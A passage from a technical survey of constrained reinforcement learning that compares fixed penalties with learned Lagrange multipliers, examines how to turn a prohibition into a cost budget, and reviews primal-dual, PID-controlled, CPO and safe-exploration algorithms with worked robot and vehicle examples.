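*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) proves the same point with a monitoring task. A robot moves between a central region and two outer ones. From the centre it must go to one of the outer regions, where it can stay or return. It must spend at least a third of its time in each outer region and as much of the rest as possible in the centre. Choosing each move by tossing a fair coin solves the problem, because the robot then spends a third of its time in each region.

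The two requirements could be replaced with rewards of λ₁ and λ₂ per step in the outer regions, with a reward of 1 per step in the centre. If both are below 1, the robot returns to the centre as often as it can and spends half its time there, which leaves too little time for the outer regions. If either is above 1, the robot stays forever in the region with the highest reward. If both equal 1, every policy receives the same reward, so maximising it does not favour policies that meet the requirements.

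Still, a tuned penalty can sometimes replace a constraint. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues draw on an earlier proof that, with a penalty weight of λ*, the penalised problem has the same optimal value as the constrained one. They also show that every optimal policy for the CMDP is optimal for the penalised problem. If the penalised problem has only one optimal policy, that policy solves the CMDP, and a fixed penalty of λ* is enough. However, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues expect that there will often be several optimal policies, because constrained problems so often need randomised ones. Even when there is only one, the designer still has to find λ*, which depends on transition probabilities that are usually unknown.

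These negative results assume that the state stays the same, and they may not hold if a record of the past is added to it. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues include the multipliers in the state and keep adjusting them while the robot operates. For the delivery vehicle, if the adjustment uses the known risk of each route, one fast trip raises the multiplier by four times as much as one detour lowers it. The multiplier therefore stays near 80, and the vehicle takes the fast route about one trip in five without choosing at random. In a simulation where the robot had to spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of its time in four respective regions, all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements.

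Penalties also become more useful when the state includes extra information. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) adds the cost accumulated so far to the state, much as Sauté RL does with the remaining budget, and penalises the reward when that cost exceeds the limit. The paper reports higher reward, better constraint enforcement or both than leading constrained methods. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) applies a related idea to long-run averages. It replaces an earlier method's infinite penalty with a bounded adjustment to the reward, which allows proofs of bounds on both lost reward and constraint violations during learning.

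Whether the reward hypothesis holds depends on what counts as a reward. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) shows that a reward that depends only on state and action, and never changes over time, cannot express a class of goals that includes CMDPs. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues) gives the exact conditions that goals must meet for the hypothesis to hold. Szepesvári concludes that the hypothesis is too limiting for problems with constraints on expected totals. But he finds that learning methods built for a single reward remain useful for these problems if the algorithm keeps adjusting the multipliers. He recommends understanding the simpler, single-reward problem thoroughly first.

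### Drawing lots over a dangerous route

Mathematically, it is better for the vehicle to sometimes take the dangerous route at random. Szepesvári doubts that engineers could persuade the public to accept this, for example in automated driving. After a collision, the operator would have to explain that the vehicle had used a random number to choose the dangerous road when a safe one was open. Using a stored sequence of pseudorandom numbers would make the decision reproducible but no easier to justify.

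An advantage of the lottery is that every trip has the same 1 per cent risk before the draw. A fixed schedule that sends every fifth trip on the fast route would meet the same average and be easier to audit, but it would put all the risk on trips known in advance. After the lottery draw, though, a trip on the fast route has a 5 per cent risk, five times the limit. The lottery is therefore acceptable if the 1 per cent is a target for the whole fleet, but only the detour meets a limit that applies to each trip once its route is known.

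Sometimes a policy needs a lottery because the state leaves out something important. Suppose that the fast route is dangerous only on icy days, which are one day in five, and that the collision risk on those days is 25 per cent, so the average is still 5 per cent. A vehicle that can detect ice can take the slower route on icy days and the fast route on the other four, earning an average of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2 without collisions or a lottery.

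Where better information is unavailable, the designer can forbid randomisation, but this has two drawbacks. The first is that, according to Szepesvári, even checking whether any non-random policy meets the constraints is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every large problem. The proof relies on a puzzle that asks whether a traveller can visit every town on a map exactly once and return home.

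The second drawback is that penalties can miss the best policy. For example, a middle route might earn 6.5 with a 1 per cent collision risk. If the vehicle cannot choose randomly between routes, this is the best choice within the risk limit. But it beats the detour only if the penalty is below 50, and it beats the fast route only if the penalty is above 87.5, so no penalty selects it. Ramirez and colleagues describe the same failure in deep learning, where a fixed penalty cannot reach solutions that lie below a straight line between two others on the trade-off curve.

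### Tuned penalties and learned multipliers in experiments

Ramirez and colleagues made the clearest comparison, although they used a classifier instead of a controller. The classifier had to assign an average probability of at least 70 per cent to one of two classes. They tried 20 fixed penalties spread over six orders of magnitude, then used the same 20 numbers as step sizes, which set how quickly a learned multiplier adjusts. None of the fixed penalties came within one percentage point of the target. The 14 smallest left the average at 54 per cent or less, and the six largest pushed it to 75 per cent or more. The learned multiplier hit the target with 15 of the 20 step sizes and reached 84 per cent accuracy, against 74 per cent for the fixed penalty that came closest to the target. It made training runs about 5 per cent longer.

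Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search might find a penalty that works. They argue that a poor penalty is worse than a poor step size because it changes which problem is solved, not just how well the problem is solved.

In reinforcement learning, a poor step size can be just as damaging. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) tuned both approaches as baselines for a new method, testing six fixed penalties from 0.1 to 1.0 for one and a range of budgets and multiplier step sizes for the other. At one budget on the larger of two maps, the average return with a learned multiplier fell from 0.607 at a step size of 0.01 to 0.405 at 0.02, 0.203 at 0.05 and zero at 0.15. Each average covers three training runs, and the figures are consistent with three, two, one and then none of the runs learning the task.

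*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) also finds that two popular multiplier methods are sensitive to the step size, which leads to unstable training or a poor balance of safety and performance. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, attribute frequent violations to sensitive parameters and delayed reactions, and report up to 74 per cent fewer violations with a new way of adjusting the multiplier. That comparison is between learned multipliers, so it doesn't support using fixed penalties.

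*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of adjustment. It studies a trained model that adapts to new tasks without changing its weights, so the same model can run with an adaptive multiplier, a fixed one chosen on training tasks, or none. Compared with using no multiplier, the adaptive multiplier lowered the average cost in every environment except Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, where it raised it. The comparison with the fixed multiplier is harder to interpret because the two also differed in size. In three environments the adaptive multiplier peaked above the fixed value, so any advantage there could come from a larger penalty rather than from the adjustment. In one of these, HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the fixed value was so low that the model behaved almost as if it had no penalty.

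## Turning a prohibition into a cost budget

To forbid collisions in a CMDP, a designer has to choose a cost budget that amounts to "never". The choice depends on how the budget relates to the probability that a violation ever happens. This relation is simple when every step counts equally, but much weaker under discounting. A budget of exactly zero causes separate difficulties.

### From expected cost to probability

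The probability of a violation is never higher than the expected number of violating steps, because every episode with a violation adds at least one to the count. If each violating step has a cost of 1, an undiscounted budget of 0.01 per episode therefore caps the probability of a violation at 1 per cent. A budget of 1 or more does not limit this probability. With a budget of 25 for an episode of 1,000 steps, the controller may violate the constraint in 2.5 per cent of steps on average, and every episode may include a violation.

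A budget below 1 is stricter than necessary whenever a violation lasts several steps. Ending the trip at the first violation solves this, because the number of violating steps is then 0 or 1, and its average equals the probability of a violation. If the trip has to continue, the designer can record in the state whether a violation has happened and count only the first violating step.

*Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) derives the same budget from the chance constraint, which requires the controller to stay inside a safe set of states for a whole run with probability at least 1 − δ. If δ is 1 per cent and a run has 1,000 steps, a controller that is safe 99 per cent of the time on average could still be unsafe for ten steps in every run. The paper in effect divides δ by the number of steps, which limits the unsafe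 share of time to 0.001 per cent, or an expected 0.01 unsafe steps per run.

### What discounting does to the cap

In the discounted version, a violation at step t costs only γᵗ, and the budget limits the sum of γᵗ × P(violation at t) over all steps. Paternain and colleagues turn this into a probability in three moves. They first drop every term after some step T, which can only make the sum smaller. Each remaining weight is at least γᵀ, so the plain sum of the probabilities up to step T is at most d/γᵀ. Finally, the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities, a fact called Boole's inequality. The result is

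P( violation by step T ) ≤ d / γᵀ.

The cap loosens exponentially as the run gets longer. With γ = 0.99:

| Last step T | γᵀ | Cap from a budget of 0.01 | Budget needed for a 1% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.37 | 2.7% | 0.0037 |
| 500 | 0.0066 | None | 0.000066 |
| 1,000 | 0.000043 | None | 0.00000043 |

The missing caps are a practical problem as well as a weakness of the proof. A policy that drives perfectly for 459 steps and then crashes with certainty has a discounted cost of 0.99⁴⁵⁹, or about 0.0099, if the crash ends the trip, which is within a budget of 0.01. At ten decisions per second, a policy that always crashes the car after 46 seconds would therefore be feasible.

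A discounted budget does cap the risk over a different period. Discounting by γ is equivalent to letting each run end at random, with probability 1 − γ after every step. At γ = 0.99, a budget of 0.01 means at most a 1 per cent chance of a violation during such a run, which lasts 100 steps on average. If the machine will operate for much longer, the designer can move γ closer to 1. With γ = 0.999, a 1 per cent cap up to step 1,000 needs a budget of 0.0037, nearly ten thousand times larger than the same cap needs at γ = 0.99. The cost can also have its own discount factor, as in the general formulation by Wachi and colleagues. But sharing one factor is convenient, because reward and weighted cost then add up to a single return that ordinary learning algorithms can maximise.

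Benchmark budgets are far from the values in the last column. SafeRL-Kit, the driving toolkit, mostly used a limit of 0.1. If that is an undiscounted count per trip, it allows one trip in ten to end in a collision. If it is a discounted total with γ = 0.99, a collision at step 230 or later adds less than 0.1, so the limit allows one on every trip.

A policy must also exist that can meet such a small budget. To guarantee this in the discounted case, Paternain and colleagues assume that some policy has a probability of at most γᵀ(1 − γ)δ of ever leaving the safe set over an unlimited run. For a 1 per cent cap up to step 1,000 with γ = 0.99, that is about four in a billion. The assumption is sufficient but not necessary, and few engineers could confirm it for a real vehicle.

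### A budget of zero

Setting d = 0 expresses "never" exactly. Since costs are never negative, an expected cost of zero means that the cost is zero with probability 1. Discounting no longer matters, because zero divided by γᵀ is still zero. Researchers do use zero budgets. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) set the threshold of Feasible Actor-Critic, a method meant for positive budgets, to zero to compare it with other methods for hard constraints.

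The trouble is that methods of this kind search for a Lagrange multiplier, and the usual proof that a suitable one exists does not cover a zero budget. Write C(π) for the expected cost of a policy π and define

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ ( C(π) − d ).

For each λ ≥ 0, let g(λ) be the highest value of L over all policies. A feasible policy has C(π) ≤ d, so its L is at least as high as its reward. Every g(λ) is therefore at least as high as the best feasible reward. The *dual problem* is to find the λ that minimises g(λ), and the *duality gap* is the difference between this minimum and the best feasible reward. In the example of the two delivery routes, g(80) is 6.8, which equals the best reward within the 1 per cent budget, so the gap is zero.

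Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that this holds for CMDPs in general if rewards and costs are bounded, the policy can assign any probabilities to the actions in each state, and some policy has an expected cost strictly below the budget. The last requirement is known as *Slater's condition*.

The proof uses the occupation measures from the linear program. For any weighted average of two policies' shares of time in each state and action, some policy has exactly those shares, and its reward and costs are the same weighted average of theirs. The curve of best achievable reward against budget therefore never bends upwards, so each further unit of budget adds at most as much reward as the last. The multiplier is the slope of a straight line that touches this curve from above at the chosen budget. Slater's condition ensures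 that the budget does not lie at the left-hand end of the curve, where the only touching line might be vertical.

A policy is strictly safe if its expected cost is below the budget. No policy can have an expected cost below zero, so when the budget is zero, no policy is strictly safe, even if a perfectly safe one exists. The theorem then does not apply, though its conclusion may still be true.

In a finite CMDP, a zero budget causes no problem in principle. Linear programming doesn't need Slater's condition, so a finite multiplier exists if some policy has zero cost. For the two routes, any multiplier of 80 or more works. The required multiplier can be very large, however. If the fast route had a collision risk of one in a million instead of 5 per cent, the multiplier would have to be at least 4 million.

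With continuous actions, there may be no finite price. Suppose that a controller can choose any collision probability p, for example by adjusting its speed, and that the reward is √p. With a zero budget, the right choice is p = 0. At a price of λ the controller maximises √p − λp, and setting the derivative to zero gives

1 / (2√p) = λ,  so  p = 1 / (4λ²).

A multiplier of λ = 10 leaves a collision probability of 1 in 400, and λ = 100 leaves 1 in 40,000. No finite multiplier brings the probability to zero. The duality gap is still zero, because g(λ) = 1/(4λ) approaches the correct value of zero as λ grows, although no finite λ attains it.

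This happens because √p is so steep near zero that the reward gained per unit of probability grows without limit as p approaches zero. If the reward per unit of risk could never exceed some fixed amount M, any penalty above M per unit would enforce the ban. Whether such an M exists depends on the machine, and there may be none for a car that passes obstacles with a small random steering error. Once the car's risk is tiny, leaving more room removes almost no further risk but still takes extra time, so the penalty needed to justify the extra room keeps rising.

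A zero budget also makes the multiplier λ awkward to learn. The usual update raises λ when the measured cost is above the budget and lowers it when the cost is below. Since the measured cost can't be negative, λ can never fall, and a single accident early in training raises it permanently.

### Neural networks and uncertain models

The theorem's other assumptions matter too, even when the budget is positive. A neural network cannot represent every policy exactly. Paternain and colleagues show that if it can approximate any policy to within an error ε, the dual value falls short of the true optimum by at most

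( B + λ′ ) ε / (1 − γ),

where B is the largest possible reward per step and λ′ is the multiplier for a tighter problem, with ε/(1 − γ) taken off the budget. Applied to a very small budget, this bound demands a lot of the network. The tighter budget cannot be negative, so ε can be no more than (1 − γ)d. For the budget of 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ from the table, the network would have to match any policy to within about 4 × 10⁻⁹. A network that falls short may still be safe, but the bound no longer shows that it is close to optimal.

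The theorem also assumes a single set of transition probabilities, but engineers often train in a simulator and want the constraint to hold for every real system that resembles it closely enough. Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees*, explain that the gap may then no longer be zero, even if a strictly safe policy exists. The worst case may be a slippery road for one policy and slow brakes for another, so mixing the two policies no longer mixes their costs in proportion. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a small example in which one transition probability lies between two bounds, and the gap is zero only when the bounds are equal.

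Ganguly and colleagues avoid the multiplier search. Their algorithm reduces the worst constraint violation while that violation is large, and otherwise improves the reward. They still assume a margin to guarantee a policy with no violation, but here the optimal policy itself must satisfy the constraints with that margin.

### Small budgets and chance constraints

Allowing a small positive budget is one way to avoid the problem with a budget of zero. A perfectly safe policy, if one exists, then falls strictly below the budget, so the multiplier is finite. In the √p example, the multiplier for a budget d is 1/(2√d), which is 50 for a limit of 1 in 10,000 and 500 for a limit of 1 in a million.

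Learning a policy that meets a small budget may take an impractical amount of data. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) bounds the number of episodes its algorithm needs to find a nearly optimal policy that stays within the budget. The bound grows as 1/ζ², where ζ is the difference between the budget and the lowest expected cost of any policy. Since costs are never negative, ζ cannot exceed the budget, and cutting the budget to a tenth makes the bound at least a hundred times larger. If the final policy may exceed the budget by a small ε, the bound no longer depends on ζ and grows as 1/ε² instead. That helps little with a tiny budget, because an allowance of 0.01 on top of a budget of 0.0001 would permit about a hundred times the intended cost.

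Another approach is to constrain the probability of a violation directly. This states the requirement more accurately, but according to Wachi and colleagues, such constraints are quite challenging to solve as they stand, and most researchers add assumptions or approximations. One study they cite assumes known linear dynamics. Another replaces the probability with the expected number of steps in unsafe states, which leads back to an undiscounted budget.

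### Finding the safe actions first

A more thorough change is to work out which actions are safe before considering the reward, instead of penalizing violations. Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020) proposed this in *Assured RL* for constraints that must hold with probability 1. Their controller receives a damage signal separate from the reward, and they show that it can identify the feasible policies from the damage signal alone. The method can be added to standard algorithms such as Q-learning.

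*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to a budget of Δ units of damage that no run may exceed. It uses a toy problem to show how this differs from a limit on expected damage. Going left earns one unit of reward and causes one unit of damage, and going right ends the run. If no run may exceed five units of damage, the best policy goes left five times and then right. If only the *expected* damage is limited to five, an optimal policy goes left with probability 5/6 at every step. Its damage averages five units, but about a third of its runs exceed that, and roughly one in forty reaches 20 or more.

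Their method calculates k*(s, a), the smallest damage budget with which the controller can take action a in state s and still be certain of staying within it:

k*(s, a) = max over possible next states s′ of [ D(s, a, s′) + min over a′ of k*(s′, a′) ],

where D is 1 if damage is possible on the way to s′ and 0 otherwise. The maximum assumes the worst luck and the minimum assumes the best response to it. Under an outright ban, Δ is zero, and the controller may use only actions with k* = 0.

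If a car on ice is so close to a wall that even full braking might not stop it in time, every action has a k* of at least 1. The car is then in an *unsafe state*, although it hasn't hit anything yet. Any earlier action that might lead to this state also gets a k* of at least 1, and so on backwards. Once these values are calculated, the controller can maximise reward among the remaining actions as in an ordinary MDP, without needing a multiplier or a strictly safe policy.

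The calculation uses only whether each transition is possible, and its exact probability makes no difference. Castellano and colleagues argue that this makes safety cheaper to learn than good performance, since detecting a transition takes less data than estimating how often it happens. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner will have seen every possible transition after

N ≥ (1/μ) log( 2 |S|² |A| / δ )

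samples of each pair of state and action, where μ is the probability of the rarest transition and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. With 100 states, 4 actions, δ = 0.05 and a rarest transition of 1 in 10,000, that is about 143,000 samples per pair, or 57 million in all.

The guarantee therefore depends on the assumed value of μ. If the car's brakes fail once in a million stops and the designer assumed that no event was rarer than 1 in 10,000, the learner will probably miss the failure and classify the stop as safe. The proof also assumes that the learner can try any action, including dangerous ones, in any state any number of times, which is practical only in a simulator. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021) studies learners that have to find unsafe actions by experience. It proves that they can do so in a finite expected number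 of steps, but also finds a trade-off between detecting such actions quickly and limiting exposure to unsafe events.

The opposite problem can arise if the model includes every remote possibility, such as a tyre bursting at any moment. Every action may then have a k* above zero, which leaves the car with no permitted action. Almost-sure constraints are better suited to a robot arm in a fenced cell, where a designer can list what might happen, than to a car among pedestrians.

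### Checking that a rare event is rare enough

All of these methods, apart from a proof based on a trusted model, eventually depend on counting violations, and rare violations are hard to count. Suppose that a team wants to show that its vehicle collides on fewer than 1 trip in 10,000. If the true rate were p, the probability of n independent trips without a collision would be (1 − p)ⁿ. To support the claim at 95 per cent confidence, this probability must be at most 5 per cent when p is 1 in 10,000:

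n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0001) ≈ 29,956.

To support a claimed collision rate of 1 in 10,000 trips, the team needs about 30,000 trips without a collision. As a rule of thumb, the number of collision-free trips needed is three divided by the claimed rate, so a claim of 1 in a million takes about 3 million. If one collision happens, the requirement for 1 in 10,000 rises to about 47,000 trips.

The trips must also resemble those the vehicle will make in service and all use the same policy. Each update changes a learning controller's policy, so strictly speaking the count of trips starts again each time.

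This affects training as well as testing. Suppose the budget is 1 collision in 10,000 trips, the current policy meets it exactly, and the algorithm adjusts the multiplier after every 100 trips. In 99 batches out of 100, no collision occurs, so the algorithm lowers the multiplier. In the remaining batch, the measured rate is at least 1 in 100, a hundred times the budget, and the multiplier jumps. The measurements are right on average, but estimating the rate to within about 10 per cent would take around a million trips.

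The navigation experiment by Paternain and colleagues used too few evaluation runs to confirm that it met its safety target. A simulated agent had to cross a square to reach a goal while avoiding five obstacles, with a required safety level of 0.999 for each. After 40,000 training iterations, the sample paths avoided every obstacle, and the measured safety was above the target. But each evaluation used 500 runs. Even if none of them had touched an obstacle, they would support only a collision rate below about 0.6 per cent. Supporting the 0.1 per cent that the target allows for each obstacle would take about 3,000 collision-free runs.

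A simulator can easily supply millions of trips, but Ganguly and colleagues warn that a policy that meets its constraint in simulation may still violate it in the real environment. Another option is to attach the cost to an event more frequent than collisions, such as passing within half a metre of a pedestrian, which gives the algorithm far more events to learn from. However, a budget on close passes limits collisions only if the designer knows how many close passes occur per collision, and that ratio may change as the controller learns to pass close by without incurring the cost.

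## Learning a policy under a cost budget

When the linear program is impractical, the controller has to learn from experience how to stay within its budget. Primal-dual learning penalizes cost and adjusts the weight of the penalty until the policy meets the budget. Constrained Policy Optimization instead restricts each update so that every new policy should meet the budget. For small problems, other algorithms have proven guarantees for every policy they use while learning. Most of this work assumes that some policy keeps its cost strictly below the budget, so it applies to budgets above zero.

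### Adjusting the price of a violation

Primal-dual learning looks for the policy that maximises L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ ( C(π) − d ), the function behind the dual problem, and for the multiplier that minimises it. It alternates between two steps:

policy step: change π to increase J(π) − λ C(π);

multiplier step: λ ← max( 0, λ + η ( measured cost − d ) ).

Here η is the step size. When λ rises, the next policy step gives more weight to cost.

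In the policy step, most algorithms estimate the *advantage* of each action, which is how much better it does than the policy's average in the same state. They estimate one for reward, A_R, and one for cost, A_C, and make actions with a high A_R − λA_C more likely. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this requires only small changes to the code of a standard algorithm. Making these changes to Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) gives PPO-Lagrangian, one of the most common baselines in the field.

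Suppose that a delivery robot has a budget of 10 close passes per trip, and that each close pass saves enough time to earn 2 units of reward. The right penalty per close pass, λ, is then 2, because the robot gains from making more close passes if the penalty is lower and fewer if it is higher. Suppose also that each policy step changes the number of close passes by 5 × (2 − λ), that η is 0.2, and that λ starts at zero.

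| Iteration | Close passes per trip | λ after the multiplier step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 2 |
| 3 | 20 | 4 |
| 4 | 10 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 2 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 10 | 0 |

The penalty λ reaches its correct value in iteration 2, but by then the robot is making 20 close passes per trip, twice the budget, so λ keeps rising. When the robot gets back to 10 passes, λ is twice what it should be, and the next policy step reduces the passes to zero. λ then falls too far, and the cycle repeats from iteration 7. The average over a full cycle equals the budget of 10 passes, but a third of the policies make 20.

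Stooke and colleagues saw such oscillation or overshoot in most of the Safety Gym environments they tried. They explain it with an equation from 1988, which resembles the equation for a weight on a spring:

ẍ + A ẋ + α g(x) ∇g(x) = 0.

Here x is the policy's parameters, the dots are rates of change during training, g(x) is the cost minus the budget, ∇g is the direction in which the cost rises fastest, and α is the multiplier's step size. The last term pulls the policy back towards the budget like a spring, and A slows the movement like friction. A depends on the curvature of the reward and the cost. The robot's reward and cost are straight lines, so A is zero and the cycle never fades.

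A smaller step size makes the overshoot worse. With η = 0.05 in the example, the robot would reach about 31 close passes per trip before the multiplier rose enough to reduce them. Yet the existing convergence proofs assume that the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy, which gives the robot time to go through many policies that violate the constraint. A larger step size shrinks the oscillation, but Stooke and colleagues found that very large ones make the multiplier swing between extremes, and the robot then learns less about its task.

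### Damping the oscillation with PID control

The standard multiplier adds up past violations, which control engineers call *integral* control. Many industrial controllers combine it with two other terms, one proportional to the present error and one based on how fast the error is changing. This is PID control, and Stooke and colleagues applied it to the multiplier:

λ = max( 0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂ ).

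Δ is the latest cost minus the budget, and I is the running sum of Δ. The algorithm keeps this sum from falling below zero. ∂ is the rise in cost since the previous iteration, or zero if the cost fell. The designer chooses the three gains K_P, K_I and K_D. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the standard update with η = K_I.

If the robot keeps K_I = 0.2 and adds K_P = 0.1, the 10 excess passes in iteration 2 raise the penalty to 3 instead of 2, because the proportional term adds 0.1 × 10 = 1 to the 2 from the sum. The number of close passes then runs 10, 20, 15, 7.5, 6.3, 9.4, 11.6. The swings around 10 shrink because the proportional term acts as friction in the spring equation.

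The first peak of 20 remains, because neither term raises λ until the cost is over the budget. The derivative term can raise it sooner. If the robot had just gone from 0 to 10 passes, K_D = 0.1 would raise λ to 1 in iteration 1, before any violation, and the next policy would make 15 passes instead of 20.

Stooke and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots, including Doggo, the most complex, which has four legs and 12 joints. When Doggo had to press buttons without touching hazards, its cost oscillated under the standard method at budgets of 50, 100, 150 and 200. Adding a proportional term damped the oscillation at all four budgets. In all four environments where they varied K_I, proportional control reduced the total amount by which cost exceeded the budget during training for every K_I below 0.1. In the button task, the derivative term also removed the initial overshoot. To correct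 for differences in scale, they matched the effect of cost on each policy update to that of reward. With this correction, multiplying the rewards by 0.1 or 10 made almost no difference to learning.

Later experiments were less favourable to the PID method. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between it and a standard Lagrangian method, even after considerable tuning. In a 2026 paper on another way of controlling the multiplier, Zhang and colleagues varied the derivative gain, K_D, in a task where a simulated car pushes an object. The violation rate was 51 per cent and the average cost was 35 at K_D = 1, compared with 99.8 per cent and 121 at K_D = 0.001. In a harder button-pressing task, the violation rate was at least 99.8 per cent at every value tested. According to *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a successor to Safety Gym, K_D is hard to choose because too large a value makes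 the multiplier react to noise, while too small a value makes it slow to react to real changes.

Other researchers change the objective itself by using an *augmented Lagrangian*, which adds a penalty that grows with the square of the violation. This damps the oscillation much as a proportional term does. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) reports that this method steadied the multiplier and brought policies within the limit sooner. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, address a different weakness. For a fixed policy, the multiplier that minimises L is zero if the cost is below the budget and its maximum if the cost is above, however small the difference. Their update avoids this switching by finding λ with a short numerical search, and the average cost stayed within the budget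 in all six of their test settings.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam and colleagues point out that primal-dual learning guarantees a feasible policy only after it has converged. Their method, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), calculates the multiplier from scratch at every update so that the next policy should already meet the budget.

This requires predicting the cost of a policy that the robot has not yet tried. CPO makes the prediction from data that the current policy, πₖ, has collected:

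predicted cost of π = C(πₖ) + E[ A_C(s, a) ] / (1 − γ).

The average covers the states that the current policy visits and the actions that the new policy would choose in them. The prediction therefore does not account for the new states that the new policy leads to. For example, a robot that learns to drive faster also reaches corners at higher speeds than any in its data.

Since the error grows as the policies diverge, CPO limits how far a single update can go. It measures the difference between the two policies' action probabilities with a standard quantity called the KL divergence, and keeps the average over the visited states below a small number δ. The policies within this limit form the *trust region*. Each update then has four parts:

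1. Run the current policy, and estimate its cost and the advantages of different actions.
2. Find the policy in the trust region with the highest predicted reward among those whose predicted cost is within the budget. For a neural network, CPO treats reward and cost as straight lines near the current parameters, which reduces the problem to one unknown per constraint plus one for the trust region.
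3. Shorten the step, if necessary, until the estimates from the data satisfy both limits.
4. If no policy in the trust region appears to meet the budget, ignore the reward and take the step that lowers the cost fastest. This is the recovery step.

If CPO could solve the problem in the second part exactly, the cost of the next policy would satisfy

C(πₖ₊₁) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest amount, in any state, by which the new policy's choice of actions changes the expected cost. This bound is very loose when γ is close to 1. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, it allows the cost to exceed the budget by 140. If no step can cost more than 1, the highest possible discounted cost is only 100, so the bound excludes nothing. Lowering the permitted excess to 1 would take a δ of about 0.0000005, and the policy would barely change from one update to the next. Achiam and colleagues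 themselves say that the updates with the full guarantee would be too small to be practical.

The practical algorithm also departs from the bound's assumptions by using straight-line approximations and a limited sample of trips, and the bound doesn't apply to recovery steps. Achiam and colleagues therefore add a safety margin in the form of an extra cost, the predicted probability of soon entering an unsafe state. In their experiments, this margin almost cancelled the effect of the approximations.

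Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) kept the cost close to the budget in tasks where simulated robots ran in circles inside a narrow band or collected apples among bombs. A primal-dual method with the same trust region often corrected too much or too little. In one task, it kept a four-legged robot's cost near the budget until the robot learned to run, at about iteration 350. The penalty needed to limit the cost then rose faster than the method could raise its multiplier, the weight it puts on cost. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept a simpler robot safe but could sharply reduce its reward.

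CPO's advantage over primal-dual learning did not carry over to Safety Gym. Stooke and colleagues report that simple Lagrangian algorithms matched or outperformed CPO in the comparison by Ray and colleagues.

### Staying within the budget while learning

Stronger guarantees exist for problems with finitely many states and actions. OptPess-LP, one of two algorithms in the 2021 paper by Liu and colleagues, is not given the transition probabilities, rewards or costs at the start. The designer supplies a strictly safe policy π⁰ and its expected cost c⁰. The budget is τ, and learning runs for K episodes of H steps each.

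Before every episode, the algorithm uses the data so far to estimate the reward, cost and next state for each action in each state, along with a margin of error that shrinks with the square root of the number of times it has tried that action in that state. It adds a multiple of this margin to the estimated reward, to encourage exploration of unfamiliar actions, and a multiple to the estimated cost, to treat those actions as more dangerous.

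At first the margins are so wide that even π⁰ appears to exceed the budget. The algorithm uses π⁰ anyway, because it is known to be safe, until the inflated estimate of its cost falls below (τ + c⁰)/2. If the budget τ is 1 and the safe policy's cost c⁰ is 0.2, the switch happens at 0.6. From then on, the algorithm uses a linear program to find the policy with the highest inflated reward among those whose inflated cost is within the budget.

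With probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is now a small number that the designer chooses, no policy used during learning has an expected cost above the budget. The price of this safety is slower learning. *Regret* is the total reward that the algorithm loses, compared with using the best feasible policy from the start. Apart from constants, logarithms and a term that does not depend on K, its upper bound is

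H³ / (τ − c⁰) × √( |S|³ |A| K ),

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. Since K is under the square root, the average loss per episode shrinks as learning continues. But the bound doubles whenever the gap between the budget and the safe policy's cost halves. When the gap is narrow, even a small move away from π⁰ could use it up, so the algorithm has to learn in smaller steps.

A similar bound limits the number of episodes in which the algorithm uses π⁰. For a toy problem with 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps per episode and a gap of 0.1, the bound is about 4 billion episodes, again ignoring constants and logarithms. The actual number may be far lower, but the proof does not guarantee that.

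The second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, is for cases where a strictly safe policy exists and the designer knows its cost but not the policy itself. The algorithm adjusts a multiplier as in ordinary primal-dual learning, but uses a stricter budget, τ − εₖ. The margin εₖ shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the episode number k. The stricter budget makes the multiplier rise faster at the start, and the slack that results later offsets the early violations.

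The algorithm can still violate the constraint in its early episodes, when the margin may be so large that no policy meets the stricter budget. The bound on the total signed violation does not grow with K, but it can be large. The algorithm's regret grows at the same rate as that of OptPess-LP, and it computes faster because it does not need to solve a linear program.

The bounds in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, the 2026 paper by a different group of Liu and colleagues, concern only the final policy. If it may fall short of the best reward by ε and exceed the budget by ε, their algorithm needs about

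|S| |A| H³ / ε²

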